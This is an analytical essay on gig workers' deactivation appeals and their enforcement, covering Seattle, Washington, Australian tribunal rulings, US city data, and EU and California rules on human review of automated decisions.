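Seattle passed the first American law against unfair deactivation in 2020. It covered drivers for Uber, Lyft and similar companies from July 2021 until the end of 2022, when a state law replaced it. Drivers could take a dispute to arbitration, and the city helped fund a Driver Resolution Center, run by the Drivers Union, to represent them.

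The Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* covers the centre's first six months. The centre represented 479 drivers and got 140 accounts (29%) reopened. The percentage is not a success rate, because many cases were still open and the centre had started with a backlog of drivers locked out before July.

The University of Washington study *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) analysed about 1,400 deactivation cases up to January 2023. About 80% of the drivers the centre assisted got their accounts back (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*). The median suspension for these drivers lasted 111 days.

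More than half of the cases concerned what the researchers called minor issues, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy of a document in place of the original. A platform that locks out a driver whose licence has expired and readmits them after renewal has not necessarily made an error, so the 80% figure does not show that 80% of deactivations were mistakes. The figure also leaves out everyone who never reached the centre, and Lyft objected that the study ignored drivers' other ways to request a review.

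But some of the cases were plain errors that the platforms' own appeals had not corrected. One couple from the Gambia had bought a $50,000 car to drive in shifts. A mechanic wrote 2021 instead of 2022 on the inspection form, and the platform closed the account for "fraudulent documents". The couple uploaded a corrected form and appealed. The platform replied that it maintained its position after careful review, adding, "Our decision is final." It apologized and reopened the account only after the Drivers Union took up the case.

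Another driver learned through the union's lawyers that the platform had linked his account to a weekday incident, although he had driven only at weekends. He could not have disproved the accusation without the date. According to the Drivers Union, platforms often gave no reason beyond "violation of community guidelines", and the lack of detail made cases take longer.

The centre also found problems that affected many drivers at once. Its staff noticed that the county had in effect stopped processing driver permits for four months during the pandemic. They helped secure a temporary halt to permit checks at the airport, whereas an individual appeal would have dealt with only one expired permit.

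Schwartz and colleagues found that platforms deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but that drivers of colour regained access more often. They take this as a sign that platforms deactivate drivers of colour more often for problems that are easy to resolve. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise if the two groups brought different kinds of cases to the centre.

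### Washington State

Since January 2023, Washington state law has required ride-hailing companies to agree on an appeal procedure with the driver centre, which the Drivers Union runs. Under Uber's agreement, the company must provide information within two weeks and the two sides have 30 days to settle the case informally, according to the state labour department's announcement, *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. If they don't settle, a panel that includes a neutral third party decides whether Uber had just cause, and it can award lost earnings.

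GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process* reports that the agreement covers about 35,000 Uber drivers and any loss of access lasting three days or more. But drivers cannot appeal if the company deactivated them for fraud, assault, harassment, discrimination or driving under the influence. Platforms have good reason to keep a suspected attacker off the road while a case is open, but that does not justify refusing to hear the case. The couple with the misdated inspection form might have had no appeal under this rule, because the platform had called the mistake fraud, and the tower-block courier would have the same problem.

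Under the law's formula for lost pay, the union adds up a driver's earnings over the 12 weeks before the deactivation, divides by 84 to get a daily average, multiplies by the number of days without access and adds 12% interest (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025, *FareShare*). If the platform won't supply or accept earnings records, the rate is $200 a day.

At that rate, the median suspension of 111 days would be worth

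111 × $200 = $22,200

before interest. By late 2024 the union had won about $3.5 million for drivers and got more than 1,400 of them reactivated, an average of roughly

$3,500,000 / 1,400 = $2,500

per driver, or less than two weeks' pay at $200 a day. The two results are not strictly comparable, because one uses a median and the other an average, and many drivers earn less than $200 a day. Still, the difference is so large that most reactivated drivers probably recovered only a small part of what they had lost. Most cases end in a negotiated settlement, and a driver with rent due may accept a quick return to work with little or no back pay.

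Proving the loss also takes work. Union staff photographed earnings statements on drivers' phones and typed the figures into a spreadsheet, and drivers locked out of the app completely could not show them the statements. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built a tool that imports the records automatically, which could cut the time per report from two or three hours to about two minutes. A law requiring the platform to send the earnings record with the deactivation notice could avoid most of this work.

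The union's latest figure is higher, at nearly 2,000 drivers returned to work over the previous year, according to The Stand's *Drivers Union celebrates fairness for Uber & Lyft drivers* (2025). Either the pace rose sharply or the union changed how it counts. The announcement also mentions $11.5 million in compensation, but that total includes other breaches of labour standards. Neither the union nor the state appears to publish the number of drivers who were eligible to appeal, so outsiders cannot calculate what share did.

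### Seattle's current ordinance

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance extended protection to delivery couriers and other app workers from January 2025. A worker is covered if at least a quarter of their work in the past 180 days took place in Seattle, or if the incident that led to the deactivation happened there. The company must investigate fairly before it deactivates anyone, except in cases of "egregious misconduct" or where the law requires immediate action. It must also show that a violation more likely than not occurred, and the penalty must be proportionate.

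A worker first challenges the deactivation with the company. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the worker can sue once the company has replied, or 14 days after the challenge if it has not. Until 1 June 2027, the city may check only whether the company followed the required procedure. Until then, a courier whose company sent the required notice but gave a false reason has to go to court.

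Uber sued to block the ordinance in 2024, and Instacart's parent company joined the suit. They argued that the ordinance was too vague and that requiring them to tell workers about deactivation policies was compelled speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction the day before the rules took effect (Courthouse News). The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld that refusal on 4 March 2026 in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle*, with one judge dissenting in part. The majority saw the ordinance as regulating a business agreement between a platform and a worker. The ruling keeps the ordinance in force while the lawsuit continues, but does not finally settle whether it is valid.

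Platforms have had to send the city aggregated data every quarter since July 2025. The city does not appear to have published any figures for challenges, reversals or time taken under the current ordinance.

### Australia's unfair deactivation cases

Australian platform workers can challenge a deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal. It checks whether the platform followed the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, which requires a warning, a preliminary notice and real consideration of the worker's reply. If the deactivation was unfair, the tribunal can order the platform to reactivate the worker and restore lost pay, but it cannot award general compensation.

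The tribunal does not appear to publish how many unfair deactivation applications it receives or what share succeed. Its quarterly statistics have no line for them, but case numbers allow a rough estimate of how many are filed. Mohammad Hotak's application of 24 April 2025 was number 53 that year, and Zeeshan Khan's of 1 August was number 185. If the tribunal numbers these applications in order, workers filed about 130 in just over three months, or around 40 a month.

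Mohammad Shareef Hotak drove for Uber until April 2025, when passengers assaulted him after he told them to stop using drugs in his car, according to the Transport Workers' Union statement *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory* (2025). Uber closed his account, later reopened it voluntarily, and then argued that the Fair Work Commission could no longer order lost pay. Three members of the Commission rejected this argument in *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), because it would let a platform escape liability by reactivating any worker whose case was going badly for the platform.

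HR Leader reports that the tribunal also worded its order to stop Uber from deactivating Hotak again before he regained the law's protection. But the tribunal found it had no power to remove the negative review from the incident. Mondaq quotes the tribunal's view that the law does not extend to "reversing the consequences of events that occurred prior to the deactivation". A reactivated worker can therefore return with the same damaging record that led to the deactivation.

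Workers have won against other platforms too. In *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered Amazon to reactivate a parcel driver's account and pay his lost earnings. Amazon had accused him of a serious violation at a customer's home. He denied it and named two people Amazon could call, but the company closed his account less than 24 hours after warning him, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia*.

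#### The Ayyub ruling

The most detailed decision on software came on 10 April 2026. Umair Ayyub, a Canberra courier, had made more than 5,800 deliveries for Uber Eats when it deactivated him for a satisfaction rating below 85%. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* (2026) describes how the rating worked. Customers and merchants could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only 7.2% of deliveries received either. Ayyub had 20 negative ratings in his last 100 rated trips. If 7.2% was typical of that period, those trips represented about

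100 / 0.072 ≈ 1,400 deliveries

so the 20 complaints concerned about 1.4% of his work. Nine came with no explanation.

Software handled everything up to the preliminary notice. A team in the Philippines or India then read Ayyub's reply, but could consider only five listed matters. His explanations about parking, traffic and deliveries to apartment buildings were not on the list. The tower-block courier's explanation would probably have failed under this scheme for the same reason, even with a careful reviewer.

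According to HRD, the tribunal held that the Code requires the platform to weigh the circumstances of each case, and that only a person can do this. It also found the rating threshold unreasonable as applied, because Uber Eats had counted ratings from before it told Ayyub about the threshold and never disclosed how it calculated the score. Ayyub's rating after the final warning was 85.7%, but older ratings kept the cumulative score too low. The decision therefore applies beyond Ayyub's case and limits how platforms can set and apply a target.

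Ayyub had lost at first instance in January 2026. Two other workers, who represented themselves, had earlier failed to convince the tribunal that the 85% threshold was unreasonable. Ayyub had the union and a lawyer. The tribunal said that the earlier cases had not raised many of the issues it now examined, though this does not prove that representation decided the outcome.

Platforms also win some appeals. Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), an automated case summary, describes an Uber driver with four complaints against him. The tribunal found that Uber had warned him and considered his replies as the Code requires, and his appeal failed.

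#### Months, not weeks

The Hotak ruling came 168 days after Uber closed the account. Ayyub waited 276 days because he had to appeal, and the tribunal still left the parties to negotiate the amount of lost pay.

One calculation of a driver's loss came to A$10,609.53, according to Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026). Uber had argued that he lost nothing because he also worked for a rival app. Few people can go without work for half a year, but those who find other work while waiting for an appeal may face a dispute over whether they lost any income.

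A tribunal will always need longer than the two weeks the Platform Work Directive allows for a platform's own review. It is better suited to deciding what counts as a fair process than to restoring a courier's income in time. A fast internal appeal has to restore that income, and the tribunal can make platforms take such appeals seriously.

### Conflicting figures from New York and Chicago

Two reported reversal rates for driver deactivations in New York seem irreconcilable. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers in appeals, said it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in one year, or 90% of the cases it opened, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*. But in a survey by a legal defence group and a rival drivers' organisation, 95% of the 154 drivers who had appealed a deactivation by Uber said they had failed,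 as did 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*.

The guild's count and the survey could both be accurate. The guild counts cases it chose to open, many of which may involve lapsed documents that a driver can simply renew. The survey includes people who contacted Uber on their own, and drivers who had already returned to work may have been less likely to answer it. The guild's president disputes the entire survey and suggests its organisers may have been victims of fraud. Lyft says the findings do not represent its drivers.

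In Chicago, only 3.7% of drivers who lost their ride-hailing licence after a deactivation between 2019 and 2024 got it back. That is about 760 of the 20,659 drivers listed in records obtained for NBC Chicago's *'Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless*. The total includes drivers who never appealed, and some drivers say they could find no clear way to appeal.

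Chicago's rule also spreads one company's decision to the others. When Uber deactivated Ceresa Cohran over an allegation that she had spat on a passenger, which she denies, the city suspended her licence. Lyft then deactivated her too, and wrote that it had no information about the incident. Even if she had won an appeal to Uber, the correction would also have had to reach the city and Lyft.

Colorado may eventually provide better data. Ride-hailing companies there have had to report their total deactivations and reconsiderations twice a year since August 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment (2024), but no totals appear to have been published by early December. If "reconsiderations" means all cases reviewed, whatever the result, it will not be possible to tell from the totals how many decisions the companies reversed.

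Uber and Lyft do not appear to publish reversal rates for their internal appeals. Uber told Work-Bites that it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in half a year. That figure excludes temporary suspensions and does not measure how many deactivations were wrong.

### How to read a reversal rate

The reversal rate alone does not show how good the first decisions were. It can be high because those decisions were bad or because only people with strong cases appealed, and low because the decisions were good or because reviewers uphold nearly every decision.

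The success rate also depends on which cases it includes. For ordinary unfair dismissal claims in Australia, the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* records 33 dismissals found unfair and 17 found fair from October to December 2025, a success rate of 66%. But employees filed 4,841 applications in that quarter, and 4,030 cases ended without a decision, mostly in settlements. The 33 wins equal 0.7% of the number of applications. Neither percentage shows how many employees had a good case, because a settlement can be full compensation or a small sum to end the matter.

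The success rate can also fall because many more people with weak cases apply, even if employers dismiss people no more fairly than before. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that the tribunal's president has warned that AI tools can draft an application in minutes and give false hope to people with weak cases.

The invented delivery firm shows the effect in numbers. In the earlier example, its reviewers left 15 wrongful deactivations a month in place, along with 243 justified ones. Suppose 40% of the wrongly deactivated couriers appeal and 70% of those win:

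15 × 0.4 = 6 appeals

6 × 0.7 = 4.2 accounts restored

About four couriers get their accounts back, and 11 do not. The firm's reversal rate then depends on how many of the other 243 couriers appeal, assuming that all of them lose:

| Share of rightly deactivated couriers who appeal | Appeals a month | Reversal rate | Wrongful deactivations corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 70% | about 4 of 15 |
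| 10% | 30 | 14% | about 4 of 15 |
| 40% | 103 | 4% | about 4 of 15 |

The appeal process is equally good in all three rows, but a regulator who saw only the reversal rate might praise the firm for accurate decisions in the last row and investigate it in the first.

The share of wrongful deactivations that the appeal corrects is a more useful measure:

0.4 × 0.7 = 28%

None of the schemes above publishes this figure, because nobody knows how many workers with a good case never appealed. An independent reviewer could estimate that number by examining a random sample of unchallenged deactivations. In the middle row of the table, nine of the 228 unchallenged deactivations are wrongful, so a sample of 100 would contain about four. One sample of that size gives only a rough estimate, but repeated samples would show whether the firm has many unchallenged wrongful deactivations or almost none.

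In the same example, clear reasons, notices in the worker's language and free representation could restore more accounts than better appeal reviewers, because they could lead more couriers to appeal. If 80% of wrongly deactivated couriers appealed and the reviewers stayed as they were, the appeal would correct about eight cases a month. If the reviewers became perfect but still only 40% appealed, it would correct six. With neither change, 11 wrongful deactivations a month would go uncorrected, or about 130 a year, even though the firm has both human review and a working appeal.

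## Enforcing the duties

The invented firm reviews its flags and answers appeals, yet 11 couriers a month still wrongly lose their accounts. If it only pretended to review flags, more couriers would wrongly lose their accounts, but outsiders would notice little difference because each courier would still get a notice, which could mention a human reviewer. Enforcement depends on whether anyone can see how the firm reached its decisions, and on what the firm loses if they find a breach.

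### Who can find a breach

A deactivated courier can tell whether the firm gave reasons and answered on time, but only the firm's logs show how long the reviewer spent on the file.

A union can compare workers' cases. If thirty couriers receive identical explanations that are supposed to be individual, probably nobody examined their cases separately. Under Article 20 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, platforms must give workers a private channel for contacting each other and their representatives, and must not monitor it. The directive also requires a platform to consult its employees' representatives before it introduces or substantially changes its software. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable expenses.

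Labour inspectors can ask a platform how its software works and for the results of its two-yearly evaluation. Article 17 also entitles them to regular figures on how many people work through the platform and, on request, their average hours and income. The required figures do not include closed accounts, overridden flags or successful appeals, so an inspector would learn that the invented firm has 10,000 couriers but not how many it has locked out.

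The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand any information they need and inspect a company's premises. They could, for example, obtain a log showing that a manager approved 300 deactivations in ten minutes. But they supervise every organisation that holds personal data, and may have few staff who understand how a delivery firm works.

A court can order a firm to hand over evidence only after somebody has started a case. It can also rule on a pattern that no single worker could prove. In 2020, a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

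### Articles 18 to 24 of the directive

Article 18 requires countries to give workers access to "timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution" and to compensation. It expressly covers people whose contract has ended, so a platform can't defeat a claim by arguing that a deactivated courier no longer works for it.

Article 19 lets unions, and other organisations with a legitimate interest under national law, take part in any court or administrative procedure to enforce the directive, acting for one worker or several. Representatives of the self-employed can request an internal review only where data protection is at stake, but that limit does not apply to Article 19. An organisation could therefore support a self-employed courier's lawsuit over a contract dispute that it could not ask the platform to review. Article 19 does not create a class action that automatically includes everyone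 harmed by the same faulty rule.

Under Article 21, courts and authorities must be able to order a platform to disclose any relevant evidence it controls. The paragraph on confidential information mentions only national courts, which must also be able to protect what they receive. A platform might therefore refuse to show an inspector its fraud rules, but it could hardly argue that the time a manager pressed "confirm" is a trade secret.

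Articles 22 and 23 protect workers who complain. If a courier files a complaint on Monday and the platform deactivates their account on Thursday, the courier can demand written grounds, which the platform must give without undue delay. If the courier then establishes facts that suggest retaliation, such as the timing, the platform has to prove that it acted for another reason. Countries need not shift the burden of proof where the court or authority investigates the facts itself, and the shift does not normally apply in criminal cases.

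This rule on proof covers dismissal, termination and equivalent action. Article 22 also forbids milder retaliation, such as sending a courier fewer orders, but it does not shift the burden of proof to the firm. The courier would have to show why the orders fell, and only the firm has the data needed to do so.

Unlike California's SB 947, the directive does not expressly require the platform to prove that a human decided to close an account when a worker doubts it. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam appeal court in effect put that burden on the company under the GDPR, but if national law stated the rule, each worker would not have to argue for it.

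Under Article 24, data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11, which include human oversight and review, "as far as data-protection matters are concerned". They can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For other breaches, each country sets its own penalties, which must be dissuasive and take into account how many workers the breach affected.

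If a platform gives its reviewers no authority to reject a flag, for example, it is unclear which authority should act. A data protection authority could treat this as a defect in automated processing, and a labour inspector as a breach of a working condition. Article 24 requires the authorities to cooperate, but a country should decide in advance which of them takes such a case, so that neither leaves it to the other.

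### Three countries out of 27

According to Simet and Bacciarelli, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the laws needed to implement the directive by 1 December 2026, the day before the deadline. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had said that France would be late.

This delay harms workers most. A directive is addressed to governments, and a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law contains the right. If a platform closes a Berlin courier's account after a two-second review, the courier therefore can't yet sue it for breaking Article 10 or 11. The GDPR and Germany's ordinary employment laws still apply, and national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

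The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline for adopting a directive to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistleblowers, more than three years after the deadline. If the Commission moves no faster this time, a government could leave couriers without these rights until about 2030 before being fined.

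### The price of skipping a review

California's Labor Commissioner, the attorney general or local prosecutors enforce SB 947, as California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) explains. An earlier version of the bill let workers sue, according to Crowell & Moring, but the final law does not. The Commissioner, who enforces the state's wage and labour laws, can investigate a breach, order temporary relief, issue a citation or go to court. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

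Suppose the invented firm's couriers were Californian employees, and the state detected 5% of skipped reviews. The average penalty for each skipped review would be

$500 × 0.05 = $25

while a forty-minute review by someone who costs the firm $45 an hour comes to

$45 × 40/60 = $30

A firm that considered only these two amounts would save $5 per case by breaking the law. If it paid someone to look at each file for three minutes, for the sake of appearances, it would still save $2.75.

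The 5% detection rate is an assumption, since the law does not start until July 2027. At these prices, reviewing becomes cheaper than skipping the review once the state detects more than 6% of breaches. A firm that skipped the review and then stated in its notice that a person had corroborated the decision might have committed two violations, which would raise the average penalty to $50. In court, the state can also seek punitive damages and legal fees.

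The possibility of reinstatement and back pay changes the sum much more. SB 947 does not mention either, but it lets the Commissioner use other procedures in the state's Labor Code. One of them, section 98.7, lets the Commissioner order an employer to rehire a worker and pay lost wages with interest, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, also lists reinstatement among the remedies.

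A worker dismissed without the required review has the better argument that the dismissal itself is unlawful, though no court has tested it. Section 98.7 covers anyone discharged "in violation of any law under the jurisdiction of the Labor Commissioner", and SB 947 forbids an employer to dismiss someone based on an output that the employer cannot corroborate. The employer may object that a missing review is only a procedural fault.

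Suppose a wrongly dismissed employee earned $4,000 a month and was out of work for six months, which comes to $24,000. If 10% of flags are wrong, and only the people behind those flags recover their pay, each skipped review adds an average of

0.10 × 0.05 × $24,000 = $120

The firm now risks $145 to save $30. Even $1,000 in back pay, about a week's wages, would remove the $5 advantage of skipping.

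In an August 2026 settlement under a different Californian law, the Labor Commissioner obtained $2.75 million for 24 hotel workers whose employer had not offered them their jobs back after the pandemic (California Department of Industrial Relations, *California Labor Commissioner secures $2.75 million for hospitality workers*, 2026). That is about $115,000 per worker, whereas 24 penalties of $500 would have totaled $12,000.

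These remedies can be slow. Under section 98.7, a worker has a year to complain and the Commissioner has another year to decide. By then, a dismissed worker may have found another job and want only the money.

### Records that expose rubber-stamping

An inspector's chance of detecting a breach depends on the records they can get. Four kinds are useful: the time reviewers spend on each case, the share of flags they override, the decisions reversed on appeal, and the results of planted test cases.

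Review time is the easiest thing to check but also the easiest to fake, so the log should also show which records the reviewer opened and whether anyone contacted the worker. Payroll records are harder to manipulate. If the invented firm paid for 15 hours of review in a month with 300 cases, its reviewers had an average of three minutes per case, even if the log shows longer reviews.

The override rate can reveal a firm that approves everything. If 10% of flags are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, they should override 5% of all flags. If the cases are independent, the chance that they override none of 300 is

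0.95^300 ≈ 0.0000002

or about 1 in 5 million. Real reviewers would also reject some correct flags by mistake, which makes a month without a single override even less likely.

This test is much weaker for small firms and for accurate software. The table shows how often reviewers who genuinely check the flags and catch half of the wrong ones would still record no overrides.

| Cases reviewed | If 10% of flags are wrong | If 1% of flags are wrong |
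|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 300 | 0.00002% | 22% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.7% |

An inspector needs to estimate how often the software is wrong, which requires a fresh examination of a random sample of cases. The cases may not be independent. If one faulty location rule caused 30 wrong flags, careful reviewers who didn't know about the fault might miss them all. A month without overrides is a strong reason to examine the files, but it does not by itself prove that the reviewers failed to read them.

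An inspector can use reversals on appeal to decide which files to open first. The overall reversal rate is hard to interpret because it depends on who appeals, but differences within a firm are more informative. If appeals overturn 12 of one reviewer's decisions and one of a colleague's who handles similar cases, the inspector should start with the first reviewer's files.

An inspector can test reviewers with planted cases whose right answers are already known, so the results don't depend on the software's accuracy. Suppose the inspector adds ten old cases with wrong flags to the queue. Reviewers who normally catch half of wrong flags would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tests (0.5^10). Ten cases are too few to measure how good the reviewers are, but enough to expose a firm where nobody reads the files. The inspector should also add some correct flags, since a reviewer who rejected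 every flag would otherwise get a perfect score.

A legal duty to keep these records could read:

> For each decision covered by this law, the employer must keep for three years the software's output, the records the reviewer opened, the time spent, any contact with the worker, the outcome and the result of any appeal. It must report the totals to the labour authority every six months. The authority may add test cases to the review queue without warning.

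Keeping most of these records costs little, because the software already logs the information. A more serious objection is that the records also let employers monitor the reviewers. A manager could use the time log to rank them by speed, which would encourage the rushed reviews the log is meant to reveal. The law should let employers use the log to find faults in the review process, but not to penalise reviewers for taking too long.

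### Why an override target would fail

If a regulator with these statistics set a minimum override rate, such as 5% of flags, the invented firm could meet it without reading any files. It could clear 15 of the 300 couriers at random, of whom only one or two on average would be innocent, or it could clear the 15 whose offences cost it least.

The firm could also change the software to add 16 absurd flags to the queue each month, such as couriers accused of missing deliveries on their day off. Rejecting all 16 would give the firm an override rate of 16/316, or just over 5%, without helping the workers in the 300 real cases.

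A target override rate would also penalize firms for making their software more accurate. If the firm corrected its location rule and the share of wrong flags fell from 10% to 2%, careful reviewers would override fewer flags and the firm would miss the target. The override rate is more useful for deciding whether to investigate a firm than as a standard for firms to meet.

Firms could also try to game test cases, for instance by spotting old dates and passing those files to their best reviewer. Inspectors can make this harder by basing the tests on the firm's own recent cases and changing the names and dates.

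### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of enforcement that depends on complaints. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent audit for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary and notify candidates. It does not provide for override or appeal. The city passed the law in 2021 and delayed it twice while writing the rules, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Enforcement began in July 2023.

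DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts fines under the law at up to $1,500 per violation per day. A month-long violation could therefore cost $45,000, but if the chance of detection is one in a thousand, the average cost is only $45.

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The auditors had made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

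The agency had also examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

In its reply, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to look systematically for violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found. Without that work, the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers obey the law, because rejected applicants who never received a notice have no reason to suspect that a tool was used.

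The law's narrow scope makes violations harder to find. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. If an employer publishes no audit, an inspector can't tell from its website whether it is breaking the law or has decided that its tool is not covered. *Null Compliance* found no audits from employment agencies, to which the law also applies, but that does not show how many of them broke it. If employers had to register every tool and give their reasons for treating any as exempt, an inspector could check whether the law applied.

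The agency has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that a new data research division helped it recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers. That case concerned pay, not hiring tools, but it shows that an agency with analysts can enforce workers' rights on a scale that individual complaints rarely reach.

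### Foodinho and Uber

Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo, over the software that manages its riders. In 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million, partly because riders had no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions, and ordered it to change its practices. In November 2024 it fined the company another €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. The authority opened the second investigation on its own initiative, after press reports about a rider who died in a road accident in Florence.

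An authority that inspects the system itself can find faults that riders can't see, and Italy's authority did not need a complaint to start an inspection. But it found serious breaches again three years after the first fine, so that fine had not been enough to make the company comply. The second fine was about €143 per rider. In 2026 judges in Milan put Glovo's and Deliveroo's Italian companies under court supervision in a case about labour exploitation, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

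The Dutch authority's fine against Uber was far larger, at almost €825 million. It was about 1.9% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, still less than half of the 4% maximum, based on figures in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, the case began in 2020 when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL worked on the case with the Dutch authority, which led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

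The drivers waited six years for the decision, and Uber is appealing. The fine goes to the state, so drivers who want compensation have to claim it separately. The case was also simpler than one about rubber-stamping, because the authority found that no human had been involved and so did not have to judge whether a reviewer had done enough.

The Amsterdam District Court made Uber pay two drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, for failing to obey an order to explain how it had used automation in decisions about them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. A daily payment to the worker suits duties that a firm can perform at once, such as handing over a location record or reopening an account. The firm saves money by complying promptly, and the worker has some income if it doesn't.

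## Comparison with oversight rules for the technology

Fines and daily payments come after the software has locked workers out, but lawmakers can also regulate the software before anyone uses it to manage people. Such a technology-level rule applies to an AI system and to the firms that build or use it. The override and appeal duties described so far are workplace-level because they apply to an employer's or platform's decisions about workers, whatever software it uses.

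The EU AI Act is the main technology-level rule for employment. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. In hiring, the provider is usually a software vendor and the deployer is an employer, but a delivery firm that builds and uses its own fraud model is both.

### Which employment systems are high-risk

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify as high-risk. The employment entry, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people. It also covers AI intended for decisions about working terms, promotion or termination, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating workers.

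The European Commission's *Employment* gives worked examples of high-risk systems. One is a tutoring platform's system that scores tutors on student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality, suspends those who stay below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and later closes their accounts. The tutors are self-employed, but the Commission counts closing an account as termination because it ends their access to work. A scheduler that gives the best shifts to the highest-rated workers and software that lowers a driver's pay after poor passenger ratings are also high-risk.

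A provider can avoid the high-risk duties if its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but this exception never applies to systems that profile people. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include a tool that checks professional licences against an official register and one that sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database. The second can still harm applicants, because if the tool misreads a degree, the applicant will not appear in any search that requires one.

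McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not stop a system from being classified as high-risk. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, advises employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision that a human makes. The law firm Ropes & Gray has told clients that hiring and performance tools are generally not high-risk, but this advice is hard to reconcile with the Commission's examples. On this point the AI Act is closer to the Platform Work Directive than to Article 22 of the GDPR, which a firm can try to avoid by adding a nominal reviewer.

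### Who owes what to whom

Article 14 is addressed to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
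- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and
- stop the system.

The second item is a weak safeguard, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed discriminatory advice despite a warning. The fourth gives the overseer a button but does not require anyone to examine a case before deciding whether to press it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for dismissals.

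The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, who are usually employers when software manages workers. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and ensure that input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 26 leaves the employer free to organise its own resources, so it sets no minimum time per case.

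Pape's European Parliament briefing, *Towards a quality jobs act*, summarises employers' duties under the AI Act as informing workers and ensuring human oversight. The summary omits the duties concerning logs, input data and suspending use of the system, but Pape is right that the Act requires less of deployers than of providers.

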